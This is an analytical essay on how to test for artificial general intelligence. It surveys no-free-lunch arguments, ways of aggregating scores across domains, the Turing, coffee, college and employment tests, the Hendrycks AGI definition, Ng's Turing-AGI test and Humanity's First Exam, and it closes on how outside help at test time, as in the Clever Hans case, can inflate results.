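Some people argue that general intelligence is impossible, whatever problems a tester chooses, because of mathematical results called the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a forecaster sees five days of weather, each wet or dry, and has to predict the sixth. If all 64 possible six-day records are equally likely, a wet sixth day is as likely as a dry one after any five days, so every method of prediction is right half the time. Predicting that a pattern will continue does no better than tossing a coin or predicting that the pattern will break.

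In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert restates a result he first proved in the 1990s, that if all problems are equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen. The same holds for methods of searching for a good solution. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often take this to mean that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that researchers should concentrate on particular domains.

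The conclusion does not follow, because the theorem assumes that all problems are equally likely. If they were, past experience would be no guide to the future, and people would do no better than machines. Wolpert himself warns against reading the theorems as an argument for this assumption. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when every problem in a set of search problems is equally likely, all methods tie if and only if the set also contains every version of each problem made by shuffling its scores among the candidate solutions. A set that includes finding the highest point on a smooth hill would also have to include every rearrangement of the same heights. They think that sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition.

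Evidence also suggests that practical problems have enough in common for one method to work on many of them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real data are far simpler than data drawn at random, meaning that short programs can reproduce them. They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks into images and gave them to neural networks designed to recognise pictures. Although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a picture, the networks learned patterns that provably carried over to new cases. The language model GPT-3 also assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and even untrained networks of the same design did so to some extent.

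This does not refute Wolpert's theorem, and Wolpert would add that knowing that problems are not all equally likely does not tell anyone which method to use. A method does well only if its assumptions fit the problems it is used on, and doing well on those means doing worse on others. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments are a reason to think that a preference for simplicity fits a wide range of real problems, which is an empirical claim that could have turned out false.

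*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) describes a second, stronger kind of no-free-lunch theorem: for every learner, there are tasks on which it fails and other learners succeed. The theorem needs no assumption about how likely each task is, and it rules out a system that can learn everything learnable. It does not rule out AGI in the sense of a system that covers the range of tasks humans can, since humans are subject to the same theorem. Testers should therefore draw problems from a world with some regularity, preferably the one people live in, rather than use "all possible problems" as the standard of variety.

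### No domains of stupidity

Stuart Armstrong accepted that no system can do well in every environment and looked for a test that did not require this. He had already suggested testing a chatbot on calculus and a calculus program on music. In a follow-up post in May 2013, he suggested reversing the usual definition, so that a general intelligence is a system that does not perform stupidly in a novel environment. The tester doesn't have to cover every domain, as long as the system's makers don't know which ones will be tested. In the discussion under *The flawed Turing test*, Armstrong went further and proposed breaking the agreed format. The tester might extend the deadline, demand a video on some theme or offer a bet with real money.

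Secrecy makes a small sample of domains informative, though the sample is better at revealing widespread weakness than an isolated gap. Suppose a system is hopeless in a fifth of all domains. If the tester picks ten domains at random, the chance of missing all the weak ones is 0.8^10, or about 11%, and with 20 domains it is about 1%. But if the system is hopeless in only one domain out of a hundred, ten random picks will miss it nine times out of ten.

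Readers objected that most people would fail, because an average mathematician can't compose music and an average musician can't do calculus. One reader imagined a mute person, picked at random from the street, who has to download voice software and use it to convince a judge. Another complained that the tests would never end, because once machines could chat, the tester would demand music and then calculus.

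Someone in the thread replied that no single failure should count. A person may have no ear for music, but it would be strange if they could do nothing on a long and varied list. A reader then said they could not compose, paint, make videos or write poems. The list therefore has to include ordinary abilities as well as creative ones.

In his own reply, Armstrong lowered his standard, asking mainly that a machine not be *extremely* stupid in any area where humans have minimal competence. He conceded that humans are stupid in many domains, that groups of people with computers and enough time are much more general than individuals, and that general intelligence is a matter of degree. He also admitted that his tests were unfair to the machine, and said he could think of none that would reliably catch impostors without failing some genuine intelligences.

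The other main objection was that "stupidly" has no definition. One reader asked whether humans would count as stupid in a world where whatever has happened before becomes less likely to happen again. Armstrong agreed that the idea was not yet well defined, but thought it worth developing. His revised criterion handles this case, since humans have no minimal competence in such a world. It also suggests a way to define the word by measurement. A tester could give a task to a few hundred adults with the same instructions and call a machine stupid if it does worse than nearly all of them. The tester would still have to decide which tasks to include.

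### Combining scores from different domains

Someone will want to combine a tester's scores from several domains into a single number. Suppose one system scores 60 out of 100 in each of ten domains, and another scores 100 in six and 0 in the other four. The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 60 for both. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 60 for the first system and 0 for the second, because a single zero makes the product zero. The lowest score is also 60 for the first and 0 for the second.

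The geometric mean and the minimum come apart if the uneven system scores 10 in its weak domains instead of 0:

| Scores in ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in all ten | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 in six, 0 in four | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 in six, 10 in four | 64 | 40 | 10 |

With an arithmetic mean, a point counts the same in every domain, so a developer can raise the score by working on whichever domain is easiest to improve. With a geometric mean, equal proportional gains count the same, so going from 10 to 20 in a weak domain helps as much as going from 50 to 100 in a stronger one. With the minimum, only progress in the weakest domain raises the score, so it is the closest of the three to Armstrong's criterion.

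Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts all three into one formula, the generalised mean. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and as p approaches minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, because a system without long-term memory, for instance, is limited in every task that needs it.

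Fourati applied the formula to results from a ten-domain battery by Hendrycks and colleagues. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 had an arithmetic mean of 58% but a geometric mean of only 16%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its true geometric mean was zero. Fourati got 16% by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and a number a thousand times larger would have doubled the result. The 16% figure therefore has little meaning in itself, though the drop from 58% shows that the model's scores were very uneven.

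To avoid relying on one value of p, Fourati averages the results for all values from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. He notes that this is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. The similarity is weak support, since two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

Severe penalties for a low score also produce odd results when applied to people. A blind mathematician would score zero on a visual test, and therefore zero overall under the geometric mean or the minimum, but nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. A tester who uses either method should first decide which domains a system can do without.

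With all of these methods, the tester still has to decide what counts as a domain. The arithmetic mean depends on how finely the domains are divided. If the tester splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and calculus, and the uneven system scores 100 in all three, it now has 100 in eight domains out of twelve. Its mean rises from 60 to 67 although it has learned nothing. This split doesn't change the minimum, but adding a single new domain, such as recognising smells, could reduce the steady system's minimum from 60 to 0.

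### The case against a general yardstick

Some researchers think such a number has nothing to measure. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, some of which conflict. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly, but their quickly changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

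In the same article, the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan disputes the usual view that a single underlying ability, known as the g factor, explains why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. He argues that intelligence tests reflect what a culture values at the time. High-school students now pass calculus classes, which almost nobody could have done a few hundred years ago, but this doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors.

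Gopnik's example is good evidence that no mind can be the best at everything at once, but much weaker evidence against AGI, which only needs to be competent across a range. Most adults can both learn and plan, even if they learn some things more slowly than a four-year-old. Lupyan's point is a bigger problem for testers, because a list of domains drawn up today will reflect what people teach and pay for. But g is a proposed explanation of why some people score higher than others, and a machine could cover the whole human range even if nothing like g existed.

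Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence is not general. They say evolution prepared people for certain tasks, and people overlook the rest. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with a program that is not hard to write. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

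Both sides can be right, since one describes what a brain could do without limits and the other describes what it can do given the limits it has. Neither claim shows whether a machine could match the human range. That range is large by ordinary standards, even if it is a tiny part of what is possible.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, arguing that a system with finite resources that tries to learn infinitely many tasks can devote almost none of them to each task. This argument is sound against Legg and Hutter's full range of environments, but less convincing for a finite range of human tasks, many of which share a structure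 that a system needs to learn only once. They acknowledge that learning several related tasks together can help, though it can also hurt when the tasks compete.

Testers who measure how fast a system learns don't have to keep adding to a list of skills it should already have, but they still have to choose which new tasks it will learn. A system might learn ten card games in an hour and make no progress with a violin. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", and let others decide what that means.

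## Tests built from the things people do

A tester can also check whether a machine can do things that people do in ordinary life, such as chatting, making coffee or earning a living. Most of the well-known tests for AGI work this way. Their inventors usually described the task clearly but said little about what help the machine could have.

### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing based the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, on conversation because a judge can bring almost any subject into it. The sample questions in his paper include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess problem. In 1950, Turing predicted that within about 50 years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questioning.

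Turing put no limit on what programmers could prepare in advance, and made deception part of the task. In one example, the machine is asked to add two five-digit numbers. It waits about 30 seconds and then answers incorrectly, because quick and perfect arithmetic would reveal that it is a machine. The only obvious way to cheat is to have a hidden person type the replies.

The Loebner Prize turned the game into an annual contest. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in a 2013 essay for MIRI that to win the $100,000 grand prize, a program would probably have to fool half the judges in 30 minutes of free conversation and also interpret sound and images. The contest ended in 2019 without a grand prize winner. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng recalls that programs may have fooled the judges more by imitating human typing errors than by being intelligent.

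In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran the five-minute version of Turing's test with modern language models. Judges talked to a person and a model at the same time, and took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. For this result, the researchers had prompted the model to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When the model didn't have those instructions, judges chose it only 36% of the time. That would still satisfy Turing's prediction, but not a test that requires the machine to seem human as often as the person does.

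The instructions helped the model to act, which is a large part of this test, but they cannot have made it better at sonnets or chess. So Armstrong's warning about preparing for a known test applies even to a written prompt.

### Coffee, college and employment

Muehlhauser lists three more tests, in what seemed in 2013 to be increasing order of difficulty. The coffee test began with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's 2007 prediction that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar home. In 2012, Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned this into a test in which a robot must enter an average American house, identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee.

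Making coffee is a single task, but it requires sight, dexterity, practical knowledge and some searching of cupboards. Goertzel and colleagues' short description doesn't mention help, but a robot that already had a scan of the kitchen, or had practised on the same coffee machine, would avoid most of the difficulty. Muehlhauser describes something similar with self-driving cars. A researcher in the 1960s might have taken such a car for an AGI, but Google's cars relied on what Muehlhauser calls "cheats", such as precise maps Google had already made of nearly every road.

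Using a remote operator would be a more blatant way to cheat, and it is a realistic possibility. Tesla's humanoid robots served drinks at an event in 2024 while people controlled them remotely.

In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot system that tidied kitchens in houses it had not trained in. Another of its systems made espresso on a professional machine after learning from demonstrations, human corrections and its own practice. Neither system passed the whole test, which requires making coffee in an unfamiliar house.

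The robot college student test is also Goertzel's. A robot has to enrol in a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and get its degree. This wording defines what help is allowed more clearly than most, because universities already have rules about it. Students may learn from lecturers, textbooks and each other, but nobody else may sit their exams. However, the rules don't account for a language model that may know the whole syllabus before the first lecture and so could get good marks without learning anything at university.

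Exams are no longer the hardest human tasks for AI systems. In November 2026, a reporter gave several of them questions from South Korea's university entrance exam (The Korea Times, *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions and estimated that it took under five minutes. The formulas in the files came out garbled, so it converted the pages into images and read those. It also wrote short programs to check two probability answers, which candidates in an exam hall could not do. The free version of Perplexity got 71 right and left two blank because it could not read a chart and a graph.

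Passing an entrance exam falls far short of earning a degree, which takes years of coursework and, in many subjects, laboratory work. Enrolment alone is also weak evidence of general intelligence. In 2025 the Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted a humanoid robot, Xueba 01, to a doctoral programme in drama and film.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test, which first required AI programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He then required only that they be able to automate these jobs, since many of today's jobs will disappear. Muehlhauser preferred this test to the others and suggested listing economically important jobs and choosing a vocational exam for each. For lorry drivers, this could be the written and driving tests for an American commercial licence.

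By early 2026, AI had not met this kind of standard. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers a definition on which an employer would prefer an AI to a human for almost any job, and says this is "clearly not reached". Some people reply that the models are already intelligent enough and only lack the right software around them. Todd answers that some of the gaps seem to be in the models' own skills, and that building the software is a big part of the challenge anyway.

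Models have improved since then at professional work on a computer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra outscored GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks with many steps, and by 6.2 points on OpenAI's own GDPval v2, which uses long projects from fields such as consulting and finance. These gains are weak evidence of progress in manual jobs. OpenAI also sells a version of the model configured for lawyers, which scores higher than the ordinary version on a benchmark of legal assignments. An employer would buy the better version, but a tester of general intelligence would want to know how much of the improvement came from the people who configured it.

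Because Nilsson wrote of AI "programs" in the plural, a company with a separate program for every job could pass the employment test without having anything more general than the Kludge AI.

### One system for four unlike tasks

Forecasters have tried to rule out such collections. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a question on when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI, and its criteria had to be precise enough to settle the predictions. A single unified system must be able to do four things:

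- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the Loebner Prize's silver award, which ranked below the grand prize;
- answer at least 90% of a set of ambiguous-pronoun puzzles such as WinoGrande;
- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, learning from the screen in less than 100 hours of play.

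In the question, "unified" means that the system is not just a collection of separate programs, each specialised for one task. As a sign of this, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and name objects while it plays the game.

The requirement matters because specialised programs can already do some of these tasks. In 2018 Uber's researchers built Go-Explore, which far exceeded human scores at *Montezuma's Revenge* but could not answer SAT questions. It achieved those scores partly by saving promising positions in the game and returning to them.

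A system's ability to explain itself is an imperfect sign of unity, though. A language model could pass the game to a specialised program, read that program's records and fluently describe its progress. A unified system may not need to be a single network, either. OpenAI described GPT-5 as a unified system, although it consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. That router resembles Hernández-Orallo's "big switch", but both models behind it could handle a wide range of subjects. A more direct check would be to add a fifth task after the developers have finished, since a bundle of four specialised programs would have none for the new task.

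The criteria also limit help, which makes them harder to apply than the required scores alone. A model that can get full marks on the Korean mathematics exam should easily reach the required SAT score, but its training data probably contain far more than ten SAT exams, and an outsider usually can't check. Its developer could therefore be unable to show that it qualifies. The Loebner contest has also ended, so someone would have to organise an equivalent.

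### Ten abilities from human psychology

Four tasks are a small sample of what people can do. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to cover the whole range of human mental abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They base their measurements on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many different tests and using statistics to find which scores rise and fall together. Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists behind the theory, is among the paper's 33 authors.

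They took ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each a weight of 10%, so that 100% means AGI:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in calculus and probability | 4% | 10% |
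| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just after watching it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
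| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React as soon as a signal appears | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The 58% that Fourati used for GPT-5 comes from an earlier version. GPT-5 lost 43 points, 17 of them in memory storage and speed. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but do not supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, so two graders may reach different totals. The paper often uses school exams as its standard. For example, a system earns the full 2% for science with top marks in American Advanced Placement exams for two of physics, chemistry and biology. The paper also uses AI benchmarks, and treats a score above 85% on WinoGrande as strong evidence that a system understands sentences. Roitblat's objection,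 that such a score doesn't reveal how a system solved the problems, applies here too.

The rules on help vary by task. The system may use a search engine for current affairs but not for common sense. Hendrycks and colleagues regard training on copies or close imitations of the test questions as the main form of cheating. They advise graders to reword the questions or use similar but distinct ones.

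#### Tools that hide a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that even honest help can make a system seem more general than it is. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases in which people use a system's strengths to make up for something it lacks.

For example, a model whose weights stay fixed after training does not remember yesterday's conversation. If its prompt can hold enough text, someone can paste in the old conversation, or all the code for a project, and the model will seem to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this inefficient and expensive, and say it doesn't scale to tasks that build up information over days or weeks. They think the model lacks something like an added module that keeps adjusting it as it gains experience.

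Their other example is search. A model that often misremembers facts will make fewer errors if it can look them up. But search hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting record of its own experience.

People use the same workarounds. A doctor who knows medicine may still check a dose in a reference book, and an assistant with a poor memory may be excellent at the job with the help of a good diary. The objection is therefore strong if a test is meant to show which abilities a system has, but weaker if it is meant to show what the system can do. A tester can distinguish a useful workaround from one that only hides a missing ability by choosing tasks on which the workaround should fail. One such task might be a month's apprenticeship in a craft that is hard to explain in words. If a system using only its own notes did as well as a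 human apprentice, it would be hard to say what it still lacked.

#### Criticisms of the definition

Fourati criticised the use of an average because it lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. Hendrycks and colleagues had largely conceded this. They wrote that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

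A deeper problem is that the abilities come from a theory of how people differ. The theory counts two skills as one ability if the same people tend to be good at both, but machines' skills may group differently. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for reasoning about pictures, a combination few people would show. The paper also refers readers to the theory's critics within psychology.

Equal weights also produce some odd results. Speed, which includes reacting quickly, copying text fast and drawing circles with a mouse, counts as much as all of mathematics. A system that could do everything an educated adult can, but took ten times as long, would fall short of AGI on this scale, though most people would probably call it a slow AGI. Yet the scale leaves out physical skill entirely, so a system could score 100% and be unable to attempt the coffee test. Hendrycks and colleagues also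 acknowledge that their examples are in English and tied to one culture.

The scores are out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5. The 57% score is a useful record of where a leading model stood in 2025, but it doesn't show how far current systems are from 100%.

### Ng's unannounced jobs

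Developers can target a published list of abilities even if the exact questions are secret. Ng objects that teams end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to any test set that exists in advance, and that each fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. Ng likes that the judge in Turing's game can ask anything. The Turing-AGI Test, which Ng proposed at the start of 2026, keeps that freedom but has the judge assign work instead of holding a conversation.

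The test goes as follows:

1. The subject, which is either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom.
2. A judge designs a work experience lasting several days and does not reveal it beforehand. It might begin with training as a call-centre operator.
3. The subject then does the job, for instance by taking calls, and receives feedback along the way.
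4. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

This is roughly what a company expects of a remote employee without a webcam. It also makes teaching part of the test. The AI may learn from an instructor, as Pennachin and Goertzel expected an AGI to do, but it has to learn during the test, from the same lessons a human would receive.

Keeping the job secret is valuable because developers now routinely claim to have reached AGI or to be close. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the one that brought AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers objected that the model's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts. Ng's design avoids much of this problem because developers cannot optimise a prompt for a job they don't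 know about. They could still prepare general instructions for office work, but those would also be useful in real offices.

Ng's description is a page long and leaves several rules open. A subject with Zoom and a web browser could hire a freelancer or consult another AI. Ng does not say whether that is cheating, though in a real job it might count as initiative. The human subject could also use an AI, and the test would then compare a machine with a person working with a machine.

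Ng also doesn't say how many jobs a system has to try. A test on a single job could easily miss a weakness in other kinds of work. Several judges with different backgrounds would be much better at finding such weaknesses, but a thorough test would be expensive because each trial takes days and requires a human professional for comparison. Ng suggested a competition in his letter but didn't announce one.

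### Tests that most people would fail

Nearly every adult who drinks coffee could pass the coffee test, but most adults in the world have no degree, and nobody could do every job on a long list. Muehlhauser called the employment test a bit "unfair" because he doubted that any single human could pass all the exams.

The ten-ability definition is also more demanding than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that such an adult has an 80% chance of fully meeting the standard in each ability. If the abilities were independent, the chance of meeting it in all ten would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. The actual chance would be higher because people who are good at one ability tend to be good at others, but many educated people have no ear for music or can no longer do calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered everything on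 the list, not just someone with a college degree.

If most people would fail a test, a machine's failure doesn't show that it is less general than a person. Passing can still be good evidence that the machine is at least as general. The employment test would therefore be a reasonable way to confirm that AGI had arrived, but failing it would be weak evidence that AGI hadn't.

Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "the range of problems that humans can solve", which can mean the range of one person or of everyone put together. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly choose the range of one person and call the collective range a "superhuman aggregate". The hiring standard that Todd discusses covers nearly all jobs, so it uses the collective range. That standard is a good choice for studying how AI will affect employment, but it's misleading to call a system that falls just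 short of it less than human.

Muehlhauser brings the two closer together by arguing that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the vocational exams, given a lifetime to train for each. On this view, a person's range includes everything they could learn to do, and an AGI would just learn much faster. A fair test would then choose jobs at random, give the machine and some ordinary adults the same training, and compare the results. Ng's test is similar, but Ng compares the machine with a skilled professional. That comparison would be more useful for deciding whom to hire, but comparing the machine with an ordinary adult would be a better test of human-level generality.

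A test also isn't better just because fewer people can pass it. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Deep Blue later reached that level, which very few people do, but it could not play checkers.

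### Easy questions and reliability

A test can also go to the opposite extreme and use only questions that nearly everyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (November 2026), has 544 of these questions, some with pictures, in 20 categories such as counting, simple arithmetic and following instructions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

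The 544 questions form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family consists of an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout. The models answer in a single turn, without tools or a harness, because Kelly and colleagues wanted the results to reflect the model alone. This makes the exam much stricter about outside help than Ng's test.

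The exam comes close to testing Armstrong's demand that a machine not be extremely stupid wherever people have minimal competence. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five got between 96% and 98% of single answers right. Given four tries at a family, these five always succeeded at least once. But on average they succeeded on all four tries in only 85.8% of families, with individual results ranging from 80.5% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

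For the best models, random mistakes would account for most of that gap. A model that gets 97% of its answers right and makes its mistakes at random will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97^4). The results therefore suggest that these models have the necessary abilities but occasionally slip, rather than being unable to do whole families of easy tasks. At the same error rate, though, a model would finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 5% of the time, so an AI in Ng's call centre would have to notice and correct its own errors.

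Visual perception questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped far less with these than with questions about text and symbols. A model with software for enlarging images might do better on the neon sign, but that would raise the same question Hendrycks and colleagues raised about search, which is whether the tool is making up for a missing ability.

The scores probably understate how well models handle everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models got wrong. They collected embarrassing mistakes from social media to decide what to test, then wrote original questions. They kept one only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models made significant progress on the exam within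 six months.

Kelly and colleagues aimed for questions that most people can answer, but one person would not necessarily answer them correctly every time. Someone counting steaming mugs in picture after picture would sometimes miscount. To say that a model scoring 92.4% is less reliable than a human, a tester would need to give people the same families of questions and count how often they get all four questions in a family right.

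## What counts as outside help during a test

Outside help is any contribution from other people or systems. It can come long before a test, when people write the training data and design the training. Help during the test comes after the tester presents a problem and before someone records the answer. This help is easier to control because the tester is there to see most of it.

### Six kinds of help

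It is useful to sort help at test time by what it supplies:

- **Formulation of the problem.** A patient describes a bad month at length, and a doctor reduces this to "fever, weight loss and a new heart murmur; what is the diagnosis?" The doctor has already decided which facts matter. Roitblat argues that people usually do this when they apply AI to an ill-defined problem, so the machine only has to solve a well-defined one. (In mathematical research, choosing the question can be a large part of the achievement.)
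- **Hints and strategy.** *Can LLMs plan paths with extra hints from solvers?* (2024) describes a language model that had to plot a route around obstacles. It almost never succeeded on a single prompt, so a separate program calculated exact hints and added them to the next prompts. Worked examples can also supply a strategy. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) points out that people who write out the reasoning in such examples have to devise at least a rough procedure for that type of problem first.
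- **Tools and reference works.** A model with a search engine can look up the date of a battle that it does not remember.
- **Memory kept by the harness.** In a long task, a harness can store what has happened so far and put it back into the prompt. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* describes two harnesses, one that carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep and one that uses memory features the model's developer designed.
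- **Correction after errors.** *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) reports an experiment with puzzles in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. After a wrong answer, a checking program sent back a message that it was wrong, in some versions with a list of the errors, and GPT-4 tried again.
- **Selection of the best attempt.** GPT-4 solved 16% of the same puzzles with a single prompt. The researchers also tried counting a puzzle as solved if any one of several answers was correct. If every attempt had an independent 16% chance, 15 attempts would include a correct one 93% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because some puzzles are harder than others. Someone also has to know which answer to pick.

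Correction and selection count as outside help only if someone or something outside the system does them. A person who spots and fixes an error in a first draft has solved the problem unaided, and so has a model that does the same. But when GPT-4 had to judge its own colourings in 2023, it accepted an answer in only four cases out of 100, and all four were wrong. It finished with one correct answer in 100, far fewer than when it gave its first answer. Current models may check their work much better, but the experiment illustrates how much an outside checker can contribute.

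### Clever Hans

People can also help without knowing it, as they did with Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Germany in the early 1900s. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to read, do arithmetic, use a calendar and recognise musical notes. Hans answered mostly by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a vet, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, concluded that there was no trick.

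The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, describes how he then investigated. He worked mostly in a canvas tent, away from the crowds, and got to know the horse well enough to ask the questions himself. His main control was to vary whether the questioner knew the answer:

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
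| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

To test Hans on addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total. Pfungst then repeated each sum with the answer known to the questioner. Because he alternated the two conditions, tiredness or the strange tent could not explain why Hans failed when the questioners didn't know the answer.

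Pfungst next put large blinders on Hans. When Hans could see the questioner, he got 89% of 56 answers right, but when he could not, he got two out of 35. An earlier test with smaller blinders had been misleading because in 39 of its 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Von Osten counted those 39 as trials in which Hans saw nothing, and by that count Hans got about 53% right without seeing the questioner.

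Hans was responding to tiny movements by the questioner. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up, and Hans stopped. Pfungst had observers time the jerk and Hans's response with stopwatches. The jerk nearly always came first when Pfungst or another regular questioner, Schillings, was asking, but the timings for von Osten were much less clear. Pfungst got better evidence by controlling his own movements. He could make Hans fail by suppressing them and control his tapping by making them on purpose.

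Help may also come from a bystander. Hans got four out of 14 calendar questions right even though the questioner did not know the answers, but his keeper, who did, was standing nearby.

### Steering a model by re-prompting

A person who keeps prompting a language model until it is right can help it the way von Osten helped his horse, Clever Hans. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls this a Clever Hans effect. The model guesses, and the person, who knows which guesses are wrong, steers it towards the answer, perhaps without meaning to. Kambhampati thinks the person then deserves the credit.

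Kambhampati suggests asking whether a person or a program does the re-prompting, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only tell the model to try again.

However, even urging the model to try again can add knowledge. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options, without repeating itself. A person who knows the answer asks "Are you sure?" after each wrong choice and stops after the right one. The model will reach the right option within four tries, and in 2.5 on average. The question contains no information about the problem, but its timing reveals the answer, as the jerk of the head did for Hans.

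Pfungst's remedy works here too. The tester can use a questioner who doesn't know the answer, or a program that sends "Are you sure?" a fixed number of times after every answer, right or wrong. If the answers still improve, the model has found its own errors.

Kambhampati prefers to have a separate program check each attempt and certify the final one. This prevents unconscious steering and makes the answer more trustworthy. But the corrections still come from outside the model, so a tester must either treat the checker as part of the system or count its messages as help.

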